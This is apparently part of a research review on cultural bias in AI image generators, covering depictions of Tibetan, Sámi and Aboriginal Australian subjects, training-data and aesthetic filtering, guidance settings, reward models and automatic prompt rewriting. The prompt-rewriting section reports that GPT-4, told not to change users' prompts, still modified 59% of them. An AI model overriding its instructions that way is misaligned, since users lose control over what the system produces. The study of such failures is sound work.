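- A picture that seemed to draw on the Four Harmonious Animals, a Buddhist image of an elephant, a monkey, a hare and a bird standing on one another to reach fruit, showed only the elephant and the hare.

ERNIE also gave the girl stereotyped narrow eyes. The paper attributes this to a Western view of East Asians in the training data but doesn't test the explanation. ERNIE is a Chinese system, so images of Tibetans made elsewhere in China may have contributed just as much. Either way, a non-Western model still produced a caricature of a minority in its own country. The illustrators worked from the same prompts and largely avoided these errors, so the prompts didn't make them inevitable.

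These errors remained after three people had checked the pictures for basic cultural recognisability, so a parent who typed the same prompt and took the first result would probably see worse ones. The paper shows which errors occur but not how often, because it doesn't count the correct and incorrect symbols in each set. Even with those counts, ten pictures from one system couldn't give a reliable rate.

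The ratings are harder to trust than the list of errors, which is more useful because anyone who knows Tibetan dress can check it. In a scene of family life, the hand-drawn picture scored 4.2 out of 5 for emotional depth and the AI picture 2.9. Participants also looked at cultural details for an average of 1.2 seconds longer in the hand-drawn pictures. The paper takes this as a sign that the details were richer and more credible, although people also look longer at things that puzzle them. For the scene in which the family prepares its materials, the paper gives the AI picture 3.14 for initial appeal and the hand-drawn one 2.71, yet says the hand-drawn one scored higher. It reports that heavy AI users identified the AI pictures 87% of the time and novices 42%, but its recruitment rule should have excluded novices.

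The evidence on the Sámi is a single image. *CuRe* includes "Sámi headwear" among its 300 cultural artefacts, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated an image of a woman in a patterned hat with fur on top. Three crowd workers from Finland rated how likely they would be to find the item in their country, and their average was 2 out of 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated it 5 on the same question, and its explanation mentioned the colours and geometric patterns.

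*CuRe* recruits raters by nationality, so the three raters may not have been Sámi. Two of them objected to the woman's face, one because she didn't look Northern European and the other because she looked Asian. Both objections rest on an idea of what Sámi people look like, which can itself be a stereotype. The comments on the clothing are more useful. One rater wrote that the hat was too wide and the fur in the wrong place, and another that the outfit might belong to other Indigenous peoples of the far north. If that is right, the model mixed Sámi dress with that of peoples in Siberia or North America.

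Scores from three raters can also be erratic. In *CuRe*, a prompt for a *Hardangerbunad*, a regional folk costume from Norway, produced a landscape of mountains and fjords with no clothing in it. One rater gave the image 1 out of 5, and another gave it 5 while writing that it didn't show a *bunad*.

A much larger study looks at how a system describes pictures, which is the reverse of drawing them. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, analysed 3,800 captions that Midjourney wrote for photographs from "human zoos", exhibitions of the 19th and 20th centuries that put colonised peoples on display. They found five kinds of stereotype:

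| What the caption did | Share of captions |
|---|---|
| Flattened or ignored the culture shown | 54.5% |
| Reduced people to a simple ethnic type | 41.6% |
| Presented people as exotic or strange | 28.4% |
| Presented people as childlike or less rational | 26.8% |
| Described people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

The shares add up to more than 160%, so many captions fell into more than one category. One caption in the exotic category described traditional wedding clothes as a "costume".

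The study doesn't show how Midjourney draws the same peoples. The photographs are also an extreme case, since the organisers of these shows had staged them to make people look exotic. Without captions for ordinary portraits of the same peoples, it is hard to say how much of the stereotyping came from the model and how much from the staging. Captions still matter for image generation when developers train image generators on machine-written ones, as the *Lens* team did. A captioning model that calls wedding clothes a costume would pass that description on to the image generator. Alenichev and colleagues didn't examine whether this happens, so the link remains a plausible guess.

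### Body markings and rock art in Australia

The best-documented incidents concern Aboriginal Australians. *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025), a March 2025 article in the National Indigenous Times, describes numerous AI-generated pictures labelled as Indigenous Australians for sale on Adobe Stock, which supplies ready-made images to publishers and advertisers. Many of the people in them didn't look Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, and some children looked South-East Asian. One man wore a headband of Native American design. Faces and bodies had random markings with no cultural or clan significance.

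In *The problem with AI generated images*, published by the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains why a random marking is a more serious error than an outsider might think. Body markings and body paint are unique to each language group, meaning the people who share one of Australia's many Indigenous languages. They hold sacred knowledge, and strict rules govern their design and use, so even an Aboriginal person can't simply make up a design. A marking ties the wearer to a particular group, much as a coat of arms does. An invented marking therefore has no connection to any group, while a mixture of real ones suggests an identity that no one could truthfully claim.

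This also makes the error hard to fix by asking for more "Aboriginal" detail. There is no general Aboriginal body design, just as there is no general European coat of arms. Okely thinks an AI system asked for an Aboriginal artwork probably draws on a mix of styles from across Australia. Copying one group's design correctly could cause a different problem, because the rules may not allow it.

Guenzler doesn't report how many pictures had these faults, or which models and prompts produced them. The pictures on Adobe's site came from contributors, so this isn't a test of Adobe's own image generator. Adobe replied that stock content not marked as editorial reflects its contributors' creative vision and "should not be interpreted as factual". But a customer who searches for "Indigenous Australians" and buys a picture with that label has little reason to doubt it. The incident also shows the limits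 of human selection, since someone judged each picture good enough to sell, presumably without knowing what the markings should mean.

Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, told Guenzler that the pictures take money away from real artists. The library's descriptions also used "Aborigine", a term that many Aboriginal people find offensive. These labels could do more harm if developers train models on stock libraries, because a model would learn both the invented markings and the outdated word from the same captioned picture.

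A second case can be checked more closely because experts compared the picture with the tradition point by point. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), an August 2025 fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, examined a picture that had spread through history pages on Facebook. It showed a thin figure about six metres tall on an open cliff, and the caption called it an ancient painting of the Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain and sacred to peoples of the Kimberley region in Western Australia.

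Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist who lives in the region, said that the design didn't represent any of her people's paintings and lacked the halo that stands for rain clouds. Sven Ouzman, an archaeologist at the University of Western Australia, listed other differences. Real Wandjina usually have a large head with rays around it, large eyes, no mouth and short limbs, often on a prepared white background. People painted them inside rock shelters, mostly as horizontal figures. Paint on an open cliff would be very unlikely to last thousands of years. Ouzman added that for Worrorran people the figure is an ancestral being present in the rock, not an image.

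The figure also had six fingers, but image models have often got hands wrong whatever the culture, so this is not evidence of cultural bias. The missing halo, wrong place and wrong proportions are better evidence, because getting them right requires knowledge of this tradition. Other social media posts shared the same picture, sometimes mirrored, as an ancient discovery in India. This is equally strong evidence, because a painting that could be mistaken for Indian has little in it that is specific to the Kimberley.

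Nobody has published the prompt for that picture, so the person who made it may never have typed "Wandjina". Whoever posted it could have added the sacred being's name later to a generic ancient figure that the model had drawn as asked.

### An invented presenter

An incident that came to light in January 2026 involved "Bush Legend", a set of social media accounts presented by Jarren, an AI-generated character who looked Aboriginal and talked about wildlife as an expert. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, a South African living in New Zealand created Jarren and gained hundreds of thousands of followers. Critics called it digital blackface and cultural appropriation, and objected that no community had consented. The entry's summary is itself AI-generated, so its details need more caution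 than those of a signed news report.

The incident doesn't fit easily under omission, distortion or refusal. Bush Legend's followers were misled by a character who looked right, and the objection wasn't mainly that the model had drawn Jarren badly. An unconvincing Jarren would probably have attracted fewer followers, so a more accurate model could make this kind of misuse easier. Better training data could help with the markings on the pictures that misled Adobe Stock's customers, but it wouldn't stop someone from using an invented Aboriginal man to build an audience.

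### Kazakh national dress in the press

In a March 2026 article on national dress, the Kazakh outlet El.kz reported that AI systems may mix cultures, change the proportions of garments and use ornaments outside their historical context. The result is a generalised style that only partly reflects the original. According to the article, a neural network learns about the *saukele*, a tall bridal headdress, and the *chapan*, a long robe, only from the pictures in its training data.

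El.kz doesn't name a model, show a prompt or describe a particular faulty picture, so readers can't check these claims or tell whether they apply to current systems. The claim about mixing is still plausible, because a Kazakh rater in *Back to the Communities* noticed something similar and the Tibetan study found other groups' building styles in its pictures. The claims about proportions and ornaments have no such support for Kazakh dress. A museum curator could easily test them by comparing a few dozen generated *saukele* with real ones.

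The article blames a shortage of pictures online and calls on Kazakh museums and universities to digitise their collections with proper labels. It also points to DE-BIAS, a European museum project in which archive curators and members of cultural communities relabel data together. The shortage would certainly explain a lack of detail, but it is less clear that more pictures would stop the mixing, which also depends on whether captions distinguish a Kazakh robe from a Kyrgyz or Uzbek one.

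### Peoples with no study at all

Searches of the main preprint server for computer science found no study that measures how general image models draw Mongolian, Tuareg, Bedouin or Roma subjects. Some researchers have trained models on Mongolian patterns, but that work tests a remedy for bias rather than measuring it. The searches didn't cover Kyrgyz subjects by name or journal articles not posted as preprints, so relevant work may exist, perhaps in Russian, Mongolian or Arabic.

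This gap matters because each of these peoples would need a different test. A test for the Tuareg could use objects, such as tents and saddles, much as Johnson and colleagues did for Kerala. That approach would work badly for the Roma, who live in many countries and have no single costume or type of house. The most likely fault in their case is a caravan and a violin in every picture. To detect it, a study would have to generate many pictures of ordinary Roma life, such as an office or a school run, and count how often the same few stereotypes appear.

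### What other cultures' results can tell us

Without direct measurements, any conclusion about nomadic, pastoral and Indigenous peoples must rely on results for other non-Western cultures. How well those results carry over depends on the type of fault in the model.

Omission is the safest bias to infer. Other audits have found that models produce largely Western images when a prompt names no culture, so such prompts are unlikely to produce Tuareg tents. Nobody seems to have counted how often a plain prompt for a house produces a yurt, but a rate close to zero is a reasonable guess.

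Distortion is harder to predict. Many nomadic and Indigenous objects have fewer captioned pictures online than a Kerala saree, so generated pictures of them would probably pass no more often than the sarees that Johnson and colleagues graded. Johnson and colleagues wrote the Indian names in Roman letters because image models have little or no support for the local scripts. Kazakh and Mongolian names have the same problem and often have several Roman spellings, which probably divides the few captioned examples among them. But the yurt is a popular subject for travel photographers, so a model may draw a passable one from outside and still get the crown or the furnishings wrong, a difference that a single accuracy rate for "nomadic culture" would hide.

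The figures for traditional dress can't be applied to the Bedouin, even though the Middle East and North Africa had the highest regional share, because those prompts named nationalities and most people in the region aren't Bedouin. If anything, the figures suggest a separate problem, that signs of desert life are used to represent a whole country. Urman and colleagues found the word "desert" in rewritten prompts for Saudi Arabia across all the subjects they tested. Bedouin life might therefore be overrepresented as scenery, while present-day Bedouin life, including the houses and jobs that many Bedouin have, hardly appears.

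Refusal has the least evidence. None of the studies of Kazakh, Tibetan or Sámi subjects reports how often a system declined to draw them. The nearest evidence comes from the nationalities study, in which the words "South Sudan" triggered a safety flag. The country's two largest peoples, the Dinka and the Nuer, are traditionally cattle herders, and a harmless request for a cattle camp in South Sudan might have triggered the same flag. The study used only country names, so it can't show whether "a Dinka cattle camp" would have been flagged.

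## How training data and quality filters set the default

Choices that developers make before anyone types a prompt largely determine whether a model ever draws a yurt when asked for "a house", and which kind of yurt it draws when asked for one. Developers decide which web pictures to keep, how strongly the prompt should steer the model, and often whose taste to tune it to. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from open datasets and models, so it is uncertain how closely the leading commercial systems follow the same process.

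### From the web to an English-only collection

Open datasets such as LAION-5B and DataComp start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their makers pair each image with its alt text, a description meant for people who can't see the picture. They discard any image without alt text at this step, whatever it shows. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that many sites write alt text to attract search engines, so even the images that stay may have poor descriptions.

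Basu and colleagues used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to, for 20 everyday subjects such as houses, kitchens and wedding dresses. Across three large datasets with English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that gave a location, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). In the LAION dataset, the correlation with the number of internet users was only 0.34, perhaps because shops and stock agencies publish far more captioned pictures than private users do.

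These counts cover only captions that name a place, and more than half of captions don't. In the LAION set, 83% of kitchen captions name no location. A model learns what a plain "kitchen" looks like mostly from images with such captions, and nobody can tell from the captions where those kitchens are. The method also misses felt tents captioned only "yurt", because it searches for captions containing the word "house".

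Captions can also mention a country often while the images show little of its culture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that captions in an earlier LAION set named China more often than any other country, but only 23% of the images with those captions showed a person. Many of the others may show exported goods, which would teach a model little about life in China.

Keeping only English captions then removes many images from regions where English is not the main language. South America's share is 26.4% among Spanish captions but 1.8% among English ones. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the harm this does by training three versions of SigLIP, a model in the same family as CLIP, on 10 billion examples each. The first was trained only on images with English captions, the second on images from the whole web with captions in their original languages,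 and the third on those same worldwide images with every caption machine-translated into English.

| Training data | Landmarks around the world | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide, original languages | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| Worldwide, translated into English | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Each version's score is the share of pictures it recognised. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The pictures in ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, come mostly from a few Western countries. A team that checked only ImageNet would therefore conclude that English-only filtering had improved its model, which helps explain why the practice spread.

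The order of training also matters. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only models on ImageNet and still do better on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the opposite order doesn't close the gap, but their landmark scores are less discouraging. A model trained on English data for the first two-thirds of its training and worldwide data for the last third reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost level with worldwide training throughout. Its ImageNet score fell to 68.4%, which is the usual trade-off.

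SigLIP recognises pictures but can't generate them. The results are relevant to image generators because developers use models of this family to filter training data and, in some systems, to encode the prompt. It is unknown how much of a five-point loss in recognising landmarks would show up in generated pictures.

### Filtering by caption match

Most pipelines remove pornography and other unwanted material with classifiers or word lists, then apply the CLIP filter, which discards every pair whose match score falls below a chosen threshold. The CLIP filter cut LAION from 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

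Hong and colleagues applied CLIP filtering to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's raw collection. They followed the usual rule of keeping the best-scoring 30%, which set the threshold at 0.243. English made up 35.5% of a sample of the captions, and 48% of the English pairs passed. From these figures, English would make up about 57% of the filtered set, and only about 20% of the pairs in all other languages would survive. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so an accurate Kazakh caption may score badly because the training data contained very little Kazakh.

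Languages that were rare in the raw data also tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which the filter removes the largest share from groups that had little data to begin with. Websites with non-Western country domains also lost a larger share of their pairs than Western ones.

The pattern is less uniform than those results suggest. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Pictures of faces that CLIP groups with Black faces passed more often than those it groups with white faces, and those it groups with Asian faces passed least often. Hong and colleagues caution that they didn't establish a cause. Sites in some countries may write better alt text.

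Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, about 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Their captions are usually short and literal, which probably suits CLIP. But a literal caption can be wrong, as it was for Adobe Stock's "Indigenous Australians", and a filter that measures only whether a picture looks like its caption cannot catch that error if CLIP has learned the same mistake.

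Quality filters can lower a model's scores on tests of cultural diversity even when billions of image-text pairs remain. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared training on 5 billion English pairs that had passed a CLIP filter with training on 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. The model trained on the filtered set did better on Western-centred tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. Since both sets were in English, this loss is in addition to the loss from dropping other languages.

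More data did help when the team left it unfiltered. They trained one model on 100 billion pairs once and another on 10 billion pairs ten times, using the same computing power. The first model named the right country for 41.7% of photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of household pictures from around the world, compared with 35.9% for the second. Their scores on standard Western tests were nearly the same. Seven languages with little text online, including Telugu, Swahili and Māori, together made up 0.8% of the collection. Raising each language's share to 1% improved results in those languages and slightly worsened them in the others.

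Kazakh and Mongolian weren't among the seven. The nearest thing to evidence on an Indigenous subject is one picture of an igloo. The model with the most data focused more closely on the structure, but a single picture can't show a trend. The gains didn't carry over consistently when Wang and colleagues built the recognition models into a system that answers questions about pictures, and they may not carry over to image generators either.

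### Filtering by beauty

The next filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scores images without their captions. It is a small program that uses CLIP's numerical representation of an image to estimate how much people would like it, from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit founded in Germany, used it to build the collection on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion. That collection has about 1.2 billion images that scored 4.5 or more. Researchers often use a much smaller subset, with scores of 6.5 or more, for fine-tuning.

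Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The table covers some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Scored 6 or more | Share | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 21.1% | 5.73 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 4.1% | 4.93 |
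| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 0.11% | 4.56 |
| Costume Institute | 8,124 | 7 | 0.09% | 4.94 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 0.03% | 4.72 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 2 | 0.03% | 4.82 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 0.02% | 4.29 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0% | 4.71 |

The first and last rows differ sharply, but they compare paintings with a department made up largely of objects. Greek and Roman art, which is not marginalised in Western museums, has the lowest median in the table. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the African, American and Oceanian collection. At the European rate, one would expect about two of 6,191 images to score 6 or more, so a count of zero isn't surprising.

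The medium therefore explains much of the gap. Measuring the rest would require comparing paintings with paintings, which these figures don't do. The Asian results suggest that flat pictures of landscapes score well wherever they come from. Of the 177 museum images that scored 6.5 or more, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, mostly by Hokusai and Hiroshige.

The filter still does harm. At a threshold of 6, it keeps much of the art of a tradition that worked in oil paint but removes nearly all the art of one that decorated things people wear, carry or live in. Felt, textiles and metalwork from pastoral traditions may be affected in the same way, but this is an inference, because Taylor and colleagues didn't test them as categories. The closest evidence is that only a handful of works in the Costume Institute and among the arms and armour scored highly.

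The filter's effect also depends on the threshold. The African, American and Oceanian images have a median score of 4.71, so more than half would pass a cutoff of 4.5. The damage would be greatest in models trained or fine-tuned on the 6.5 subset.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the works but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or more. This suggests that a picture of a white yurt on a green slope below a mountain would be more likely to pass the filter than a close photograph of a worn felt panel. If so, the filter would keep pictures of yurts as scenery and remove those that show how people make and furnish them. Nobody has tested this directly.

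The captions complicate the picture further. For each of a list of identity words, Taylor and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the word occurs among the high-scoring images with how often it occurs overall:

PMI = log( share of captions with the word at 6.5 and above / share of captions with the word overall )

A positive value means the word is over-represented among the top-scoring images. Images with captions mentioning Asian or African communities were more likely to reach 6.5 than those with captions mentioning European, Caucasian or Latin American ones. Images with captions mentioning Muslims were less likely than chance to reach it. The European result may only reflect that people seldom write "European" under a picture of a European. The high score for African subjects could come from travel portraits rather than pictures of ordinary life.

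The predictor's training data partly explains which images it favours. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where voters scored each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes. Its training used those scores as a general measure of beauty. Another 34% of the images were AI-generated pictures that volunteer enthusiasts rated in 2022, and fifty of these volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the design and the mix of data largely by his own judgement of the results, and asked others to improve on it.

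Developers have used the predictor on both company and open datasets, and newer teams, such as LLaDA-Image's, have their own versions of the scoring step. How museum objects score under those newer versions is an open question.

### What the model learns, and what guidance does to it

Training loses some of the variety that remains after filtering. To see how much survives, Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.3, trained on LAION's English captions, to generate 250 pictures for each pairing of a subject and a country. They used prompts such as "photo of a house in Kenya" and compared the results with real photographs from the training data.

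Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble some real one, was moderate to high. Recall, the share of real pictures that some generated one resembles, was close to zero. The model's pictures were believable but repetitive. The real photographs were 2.7 times as diverse as the generated pictures on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. Part of that difference may come from framing, because the generated pictures were often close-ups. This is also an early model, and newer ones may well cover more.

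A large number of training pictures doesn't guarantee variety. Norway has many, but they are less diverse than Mexico's because they mostly show mountains, views and bridges. Adding images of an under-documented tradition could also fail to add variety if they all show the same scene.

Guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, can narrow the range further. At each step of removing noise, the program makes one prediction that uses the prompt and another that ignores it. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

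guided prediction = w × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it)

With w = 1, the model simply follows what it learned for that prompt. Developers usually set w higher, because the pictures look sharper and match the prompt better. The textbook account of the result is:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^w

Here x is a picture and c is the prompt. p(x) is how common such a picture is overall, and p(c|x) is how well the prompt fits it as a caption. As *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains, setting w above 1 gives extra weight to the pictures that fit the prompt best.

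Suppose that a model has learned two kinds of yurt picture, a white tent on a tourist meadow and a family's lived-in interior, and that the two are equally common. Suppose also that the caption "a Kazakh yurt" fits the meadow twice as well, perhaps because travel sites use those words. The formula then gives these shares:

| Guidance (w) | Meadow pictures for each interior | Share of meadow pictures |
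|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 7.5 | about 181 | 99.5% |

The last value, 7.5, is a common default in Stable Diffusion software. A hundred pictures would include about 33 interiors on average at w = 1, but at w = 7.5 they would more likely than not include none. The model has learned what an interior looks like, but at that setting it almost never produces one.

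The same arithmetic helps explain why models omit some traditions by default. If "a house" fits a picture of a brick house ten times as well as a picture of a yurt, guidance at 7.5 favours the brick house by more than 30 million to one, before allowing for the rarity of yurt pictures. Rarity enters the formula only through p(x), which guidance doesn't raise to a power. If interiors were ten times rarer than meadows but fitted the caption equally well, the ratio would stay at ten to one at any guidance setting. Guidance magnifies differences in how well the captions fit, so vague or careless captions in the training data can do more harm than a shortage of pictures.

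Real systems only approximate this formula. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses a simple case where Bradley and Nakkiran proved that the guided steps lead to a different result. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues worked out exactly what happens in a simplified model, which represents the pictures that suit a prompt as several clusters and pictures in general as one broad cloud around them.

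In their model, guidance pushes each cluster away from the centre of the cloud in proportion to w, which exaggerates whatever sets that cluster apart. It also draws the results towards a single image, the one the model would produce from a blank start with no random noise. This pull is limited, so variety shrinks but doesn't disappear. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models. The ratio of 181 to 1 therefore shows the direction of the change, which may be much smaller in a real system.

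Exaggeration could matter as much as lost variety. If patterned robes distinguish pictures captioned "Mongolian" from pictures in general, stronger guidance should produce more pattern. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that guidance above 1 often oversaturates colours too. This may contribute to flattening, but none of these papers tests pictures of named cultures.

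### Tuning to people's preferences

After the main training, many developers show people pairs of generated pictures, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answer. They then either tune the image model to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly, or generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score.

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that this process imposes one standard of beauty even on users who ask for something else. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request unconventional qualities, such as murky light, clashing colours or sad expressions. They then gave reward models a picture made from each version of a caption and checked which picture scored higher for the rewritten one. A large language model supplied the right answers, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

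CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, picked the picture that fit the prompt 91% of the time. HPSv3, a recent reward model, did so 38% of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, which would put human art tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Generated pictures showed the same effect. When the prompt asked for an unconventional picture, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned on an earlier reward model from the same series, failed to improve on the conventional picture in about 64% of cases.

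Companies can defend making attractive pictures the default on the grounds that most users want them. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the prompt leaves the matter open, but they object to it overriding an explicit request. Their argument therefore applies when a model distorts a cultural tradition the user has named, but largely not when it leaves out traditions the prompt doesn't mention. A user who asks for a smoky tent interior and gets a bright, spotless one would have the complaint they describe, though they tested visual qualities and emotions, not named traditions.

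The clearest evidence on defaults concerns people's appearance. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from generated pictures of people and repeatedly adjusted the random starting noise to raise the reward score. The prompts didn't mention race. With two common reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black subjects were then classified as white. This procedure pushes each picture hard towards a high score, so ordinary tuning may have a weaker effect. But the result shows that the scores favour pictures classified as white when the prompt doesn't mention race.

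Some of the bias in reward models comes from the people whose preferences they are trained on. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in the preference data and traced them into the reward models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models trained on human choices give attractive faces higher scores regardless of the caption.

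Preference data can also help, as it did for UnifiedReward, the scorer that came closest to local raters in *CulturalFrames*. Guo and colleagues found that FLUX Krea, whose makers tuned it to their own taste and tried to avoid a typical "AI look", followed the unconventional prompts better than any other FLUX model they tried. The outcome depends on whose preferences developers collect and how they handle disagreement. For HPSv3, nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and its makers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. If most annotators preferred a yurt with the wrong crown and one Kazakh annotator objected, the pair would probably either be excluded or count in favour of the wrong crown.

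## How automatic prompt rewriting adds stereotypes

Text-to-image systems often rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it. When Urman and colleagues sent "a lawyer in Finland" to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, the rewritten prompt put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif. An image model that follows such instructions will draw the stereotype no matter how good its training data was.

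### Why companies rewrite prompts, and what users see

Companies rewrite prompts mainly to get more attractive pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model GPT-4 filled in vague requests with "interesting details". The same step enforced company rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. People in early test pictures were mostly white, young and female, so to reduce bias OpenAI tuned the rewriter to describe more varied people. The company also noticed a tendency towards a Western point of view, and warned that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases.

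OpenAI ran an internal test of how well prompts rewritten by several set-ups matched its guidelines. The released version scored 64.0. Passing the text through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI kept the simpler version because of the extra delay and other trade-offs.

Developers can often read the rewritten prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* explains that the system returns it in a separate data field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter that is on by default, though developers can switch it off. When it is on, they get the rewritten text back only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft gave its DALL-E 3 customers no way to switch rewriting off. xAI stopped returning the text around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues couldn't include its system in their study. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026)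 trains the text encoder to do the rewriter's job, which would leave no revised prompt to inspect.

Asking the rewriter to leave a prompt alone doesn't reliably work either. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which participants tried to reproduce a target picture. For one group, the researchers told GPT-4 not to change the prompts, but it still modified 59% of them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* reports that rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%. Copying a picture requires precision, so rewriting may do less harm to people with only a vague idea, or even help them. But a Kazakh user who describes the crown of a yurt exactly is in much the same position as the participants.

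### How WORLDVIEW scores a rewritten prompt

Urman and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW benchmark to examine both the rewritten text and the finished picture. They wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a couple", "a party" or "a person doing sports". They sent each one to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairs of a language and a place, such as Finnish for Finland and Swedish for Finland, for a total of 8,960 prompts per model.

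Contextual markedness measures how much the rewritten text changes when the prompt names a place:

contextual markedness = 1 − cos(u, v)

Here u and v are the long lists of numbers that a language model produces for the rewritten prompt without a place and with one. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. As a toy example with two numbers per text, let u be (1, 0). If v is (0.8, 0.6) for one country, the cosine is 0.8 and the markedness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If v is (0.6, 0.8) for another, the markedness is 0.4, so naming the second country moves the text twice as far from the version without a place on this scale.

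High markedness isn't a fault in itself, since a party in Morocco should read differently from a party nowhere in particular. Cultural flattening gets closer to the problem by looking for the same few words in every prompt:

cultural flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the vocabulary in a country's rewritten prompts that is distinctive of that country. Spread is the share of prompts that contain any of the ten most distinctive words. The score is the average of the two. Suppose that a rewriter uses 200 different words in 50 prompts about Kazakhstan, that 40 of them are distinctive, and that 45 of the prompts contain "steppe", "yurt" or another of the top ten. Its score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55. A second rewriter uses 80 distinctive words out of 200, but mostly where they fit, so the top ten appear in only 15 prompts. It scores lower, at (0.40 + 0.30) / 2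 = 0.35, even though it uses more local vocabulary.

### Which places the rewriters change most

The United States had the lowest markedness with all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35. This strengthens the case for a specifically American default, which Seo and colleagues couldn't establish because their sample included only one Western country.

The table shows the four words that most set each place's rewritten prompts apart.

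| Place (prompt language) | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, abaya, thobe, dune | arab, desert, thobe, palm | ghutra, thobe, thobes, abayas |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern | nordic, snowy, winter, snow | pine, nordic, snow, birch |
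| Switzerland (French) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alpine, mountain, chalet, alps | alps, chalet, snow, alpine |
| China (Simplified Chinese) | han, uighur, hui, zhuang | neon, lion, skyscraper, information | dragon, skyscraper, noodle, bamboo |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

A *thobe* is a long robe, a *ghutra* a headscarf, *koshary* an Egyptian dish and a *felucca* a sailing boat. Each word fits its country, but prompt rewriting adds such details where the prompt doesn't call for them. "A person doing sports in Egypt" became a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids behind, and DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala when asked for an Australian opposition politician.

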